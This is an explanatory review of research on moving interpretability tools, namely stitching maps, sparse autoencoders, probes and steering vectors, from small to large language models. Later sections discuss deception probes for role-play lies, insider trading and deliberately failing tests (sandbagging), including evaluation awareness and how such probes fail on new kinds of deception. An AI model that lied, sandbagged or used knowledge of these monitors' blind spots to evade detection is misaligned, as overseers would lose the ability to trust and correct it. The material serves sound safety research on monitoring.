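A tool is harder to move than an idea, because a probe for a small model has the wrong number of entries for a larger one. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), the solution is an affine map, which adds a shift to the kind of linear map that Csordás and colleagues trained between two Qwen2.5 models:

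h_large ≈ h_small · P + b

Chen and colleagues train P and b by running the same web text through both models. They simultaneously train a second map in the opposite direction, and add a penalty when mapping a vector from the small model to the large one and back does not return the original. To pair layers, they pick a layer in the small model, filter out minor directions, and choose the large model's layer whose vectors correlate most strongly with those of the small model's layer.

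They tested each map by running the small model up to the chosen layer, using the map to convert its vectors, and running the large model's remaining layers on the result. The table gives the next-token loss in nats. Layer numbers count the layers that have already run.

| Models | Layer in smaller model | Matched layer in larger model | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
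| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 4 of 12 (0.33) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 6 of 12 (0.50) | 10 of 24 (0.42) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 20 of 26 (0.77) | 33 of 42 (0.79) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

Chen and colleagues describe the joined models as close to the originals. This is fair for GPT-2, where the joined model matches the smaller original, but the joined Gemma model does worse than either original, with a perplexity of about 27 compared with 12 and 11. The map loses a good deal, though it preserves enough for the joined model to make sensible predictions.

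### Features, probes and steering vectors

The most expensive tool they moved was a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that rewrites a residual vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b

Each direction d is called a feature, and most of the strengths f are zero for any one token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the last comma in a list". To use a small model's SAE on a large model, Chen and colleagues map the large model's vector into the small model's space, apply the SAE and map the result back.

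Without further training, the moved SAE worked much less well. In Gemma, the share of variation it failed to reproduce rose from 21% in the 2B model to 42% in the 9B, and in GPT-2 it rose from 11% to 39%. The SAE was more useful as a starting point for training, since training one for Pythia-160M to a high standard took 30 to 50% less computation when it began from the 70M model's SAE.

Some of the loss is unavoidable because the large model's vectors have more entries, and the moved SAE can only detect directions that are preserved when those vectors are mapped to the smaller width. Grammatical features moved fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to move either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra width for more specific meanings. If so, a safety researcher who relies on a moved SAE could miss a concept that only the larger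 model has.

On eight text-classification tasks, a simple probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to the 160M model's mapped vectors was on average about as accurate as one trained directly on the 160M model. But probes built from SAE features transferred poorly on code and language identification until the researchers retrained them.

Steering vectors gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 9B reply in another European language, using either a vector made for the 9B model or one transferred from the 2B model. The table shows five of the 20 languages.

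| Language | Replies in that language, own vector | Moved vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The averages over all 20 languages are about 32% and 22%, but the results are uneven across languages. The moved vector tended to work for languages that are common on the web. In French, it worked much better than the 9B model's own vector, so a failure in the larger model does not always come from the transfer.

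Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect the special tokens that mark turns in a chat are the cause, because the maps were trained only on web text. This matters for safety tools, which usually have to work on chats.

The models in each pair come from one family and share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. This simplifies the method because both models have a vector for the same token. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also covers moves from smaller to larger models of one family, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B could steer the 8B model. These results don't show that a tool could be moved from Llama to Qwen.

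### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) made the largest jump in model size, moving a steering vector from Qwen3 1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models. The vector discourages the model from re-checking its work, which shortens its written reasoning. Vitenko fitted an affine map to each larger model at about 70% of its depth and tuned the steering strength separately. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the residual vector. The table shows the results on 400 maths problems, and its last column gives the change in accuracy on a harder set of competition problems.

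| Model | Type | Layer | Strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy (points) | Competition accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Dense | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 30% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | Dense | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 32% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | Experts | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 30% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | Experts | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 35% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the effect comes from the direction, not the map. The best strength does not depend simply on model size, and too much is harmful. At a strength of 2, the 235B model hit the length limit in 39% of its attempts on the competition problems. The side effects also transferred, since models of every size lost accuracy on those problems.

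Vitenko also tried to interpret larger models with a tool trained on Qwen3 1.7B. The tool consists of two networks, one that describes a residual vector in words and one that rebuilds the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors captured 63% of the variation in the 1.7B model, but only 33% in the 8B and 39% in the 30B. Vitenko then looked at places where the small and large models read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The descriptions mostly described the text and barely reflected that difference, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.19.

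The same caution applies to probes moved from a small model to a larger one. A probe for topic or grammar only has to recover properties of the text, which a small model may represent as well as a large one. But a lie detector has to pick up information or goals represented in the larger model, and the small model may have nothing that corresponds to them.

### Reusing a relative depth

A simpler approach is to train a new probe on each model at the same relative depth. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested deception probes at layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, or 27.5% of the depth, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. In a 32-layer model, the same relative depth is 0.275 × 32 = 8.8, or about layer 9.

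Wolfram and Schein found that layers at similar relative depths tend to resemble each other across models, which gives the rule some support. But the match is rough because the shared sequence is stretched in some models and squeezed in others, so the true counterpart of layer 22 could lie above or below layer 9.

In the stitching experiments, matching layers by relative depth was less accurate halfway up the smaller model than higher up. It would have paired layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 6 of the 160M model, but the strongest match was layer 4. In Gemma, where the researchers started three quarters of the way up, it would have been off by only about one layer. Vitenko's tests were also in the upper layers. A small sweep of the 8B model found similar results from layers 22 to 30 of 36, while layer 18 was too weak. Three pairs and one sweep are little evidence, but they suggest that matching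 by relative depth is safer at 70% of the depth than at 50%. None of them tested a layer as low as 27.5%.

Placing a probe too early is probably worse than placing it too late. Suppose a signal enters the residual stream at layer 20 of the 80-layer model, a quarter of the way up, but at layer 16 of the 32-layer model, halfway up. A probe at layer 22 of the large model can read it. A probe at about the same relative depth in the small model, layer 9, is seven layers too early, and more training data won't help because no layer has written the signal yet. If the signal instead entered the small model at layer 5, the probe could probably still read it, since the stream keeps what earlier layers added unless later ones erase it. The best layer for reading evaluation awareness seemed to move from late to early in two model families, so such shifts may be real.

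### Wrong layer or wrong direction?

In 2026, another researcher applied the 27.5% rule to five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They trained new probes for each model, each on one of three kinds of deception (role-play, insider trading and deliberately failing a test), and tested them on the other two. On new examples of the same kind, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other kinds, the average over 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate failure scored between 0.157 and 0.273.

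This test used only one depth in each model, so it cannot show whether the layer was wrong. The very low scores suggest a problem with the direction. If the layer had held nothing relevant, the scores should have been close to 0.5. A score of 0.2 means the probe had learned something that was reversed in the new data, perhaps a difference in format. Another layer might still contain a direction that works for both kinds of data.

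A follow-up on Llama 3.2 3B kept the probe at the same depth but trained and applied it on only the last four tokens of each reply instead of all of them. This raised the score from 0.22 to 0.58, which is still poor but shows that the reversal depended on something other than the layer. The failure may also have nothing to do with model size, because the small models were given replies written by the 70B model, and there are no matching results for the 70B model itself.

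Separating the two explanations takes a comparison in which only the layer changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* includes one for Gemma 3 12B and 27B. According to the Papernotes summary, it has three conditions:

1. Train a probe on one kind of deception at the best layer for that kind, and test it on another kind.
2. Apply the same probe at the best layer for the second kind.
3. Train a new probe at that layer, still using only the first kind.

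The direction was the main problem in the 12B and 27B models. The later conditions should have scored much better if the layer were the problem, but the net change was slightly negative (−0.048 in the 12B model and −0.028 in the 27B), and large gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* also suggests that the choice of direction matters. Limiting a probe to a few well-chosen directions in Llama 3.1 8B closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable selection on insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate failure. The directions the original probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training data.

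### When the architecture changes

Larger models often differ from small ones in design as well as size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares circuits in dense and mixture-of-experts models with about a billion parameters and finds that the details do not carry over from one type to the other. If the same is true at 70 billion parameters and above, each large model would need its own circuit analysis. Some broader patterns may still carry over. Heads that attend to the previous token formed within the first 0.3 to 2% of training in all three set-ups, and within about the first 0.7% in Trott's Pythia models.

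Vitenko's steering vector transferred from a dense model to two mixture-of-experts models. This is consistent with the circuit results because both designs have a residual stream, and a map between two streams does not depend on which components wrote to them. A finding about one MLP is harder to translate when the larger model has replaced it with hundreds of experts. Newer residual designs remove even the shared stream. DeepSeek-V4 has four parallel vectors per token, so a researcher would first have to decide which of them to map. None of these experiments covers such a model.

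### What to repeat on the larger model

A layer sweep is the check that needs the least computation. One run of the model produces the vectors for every layer, and linear probes take little computation to train, so testing every fourth layer of an 80-layer model means training just 20 probes. The researcher should choose the layer on one set of prompts and score it on another, and should compare the scores across all the tested layers. If many neighboring layers score about equally well, the exact choice among them matters little, but a single sharp peak may be luck. The sweep should also compare different choices of tokens, because that choice changed the deception results so much.

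A causal test shows whether the larger model uses the information a probe finds. To test a probe or steering vector, researchers add or remove the direction and check that this changes the behaviour more than a random vector of the same length does. To test a circuit, they replace the outputs of the suspected components. Measuring each component's direct contribution to the answer is not enough. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when Lieberum and colleagues replaced their outputs and let the rest of the model respond.

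Data from a new distribution is the hardest check to pass. Researchers at Anthropic got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out. The shift can also be as ordinary as a change in input length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing misuse probe designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long.

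When a probe is moved from a small model to a larger one through a map, it also makes sense to run the small model on the same text and apply the original probe there. If the moved probe does no better than the original, it may only be detecting information in the text itself, and its score is not evidence of what the larger model represents.
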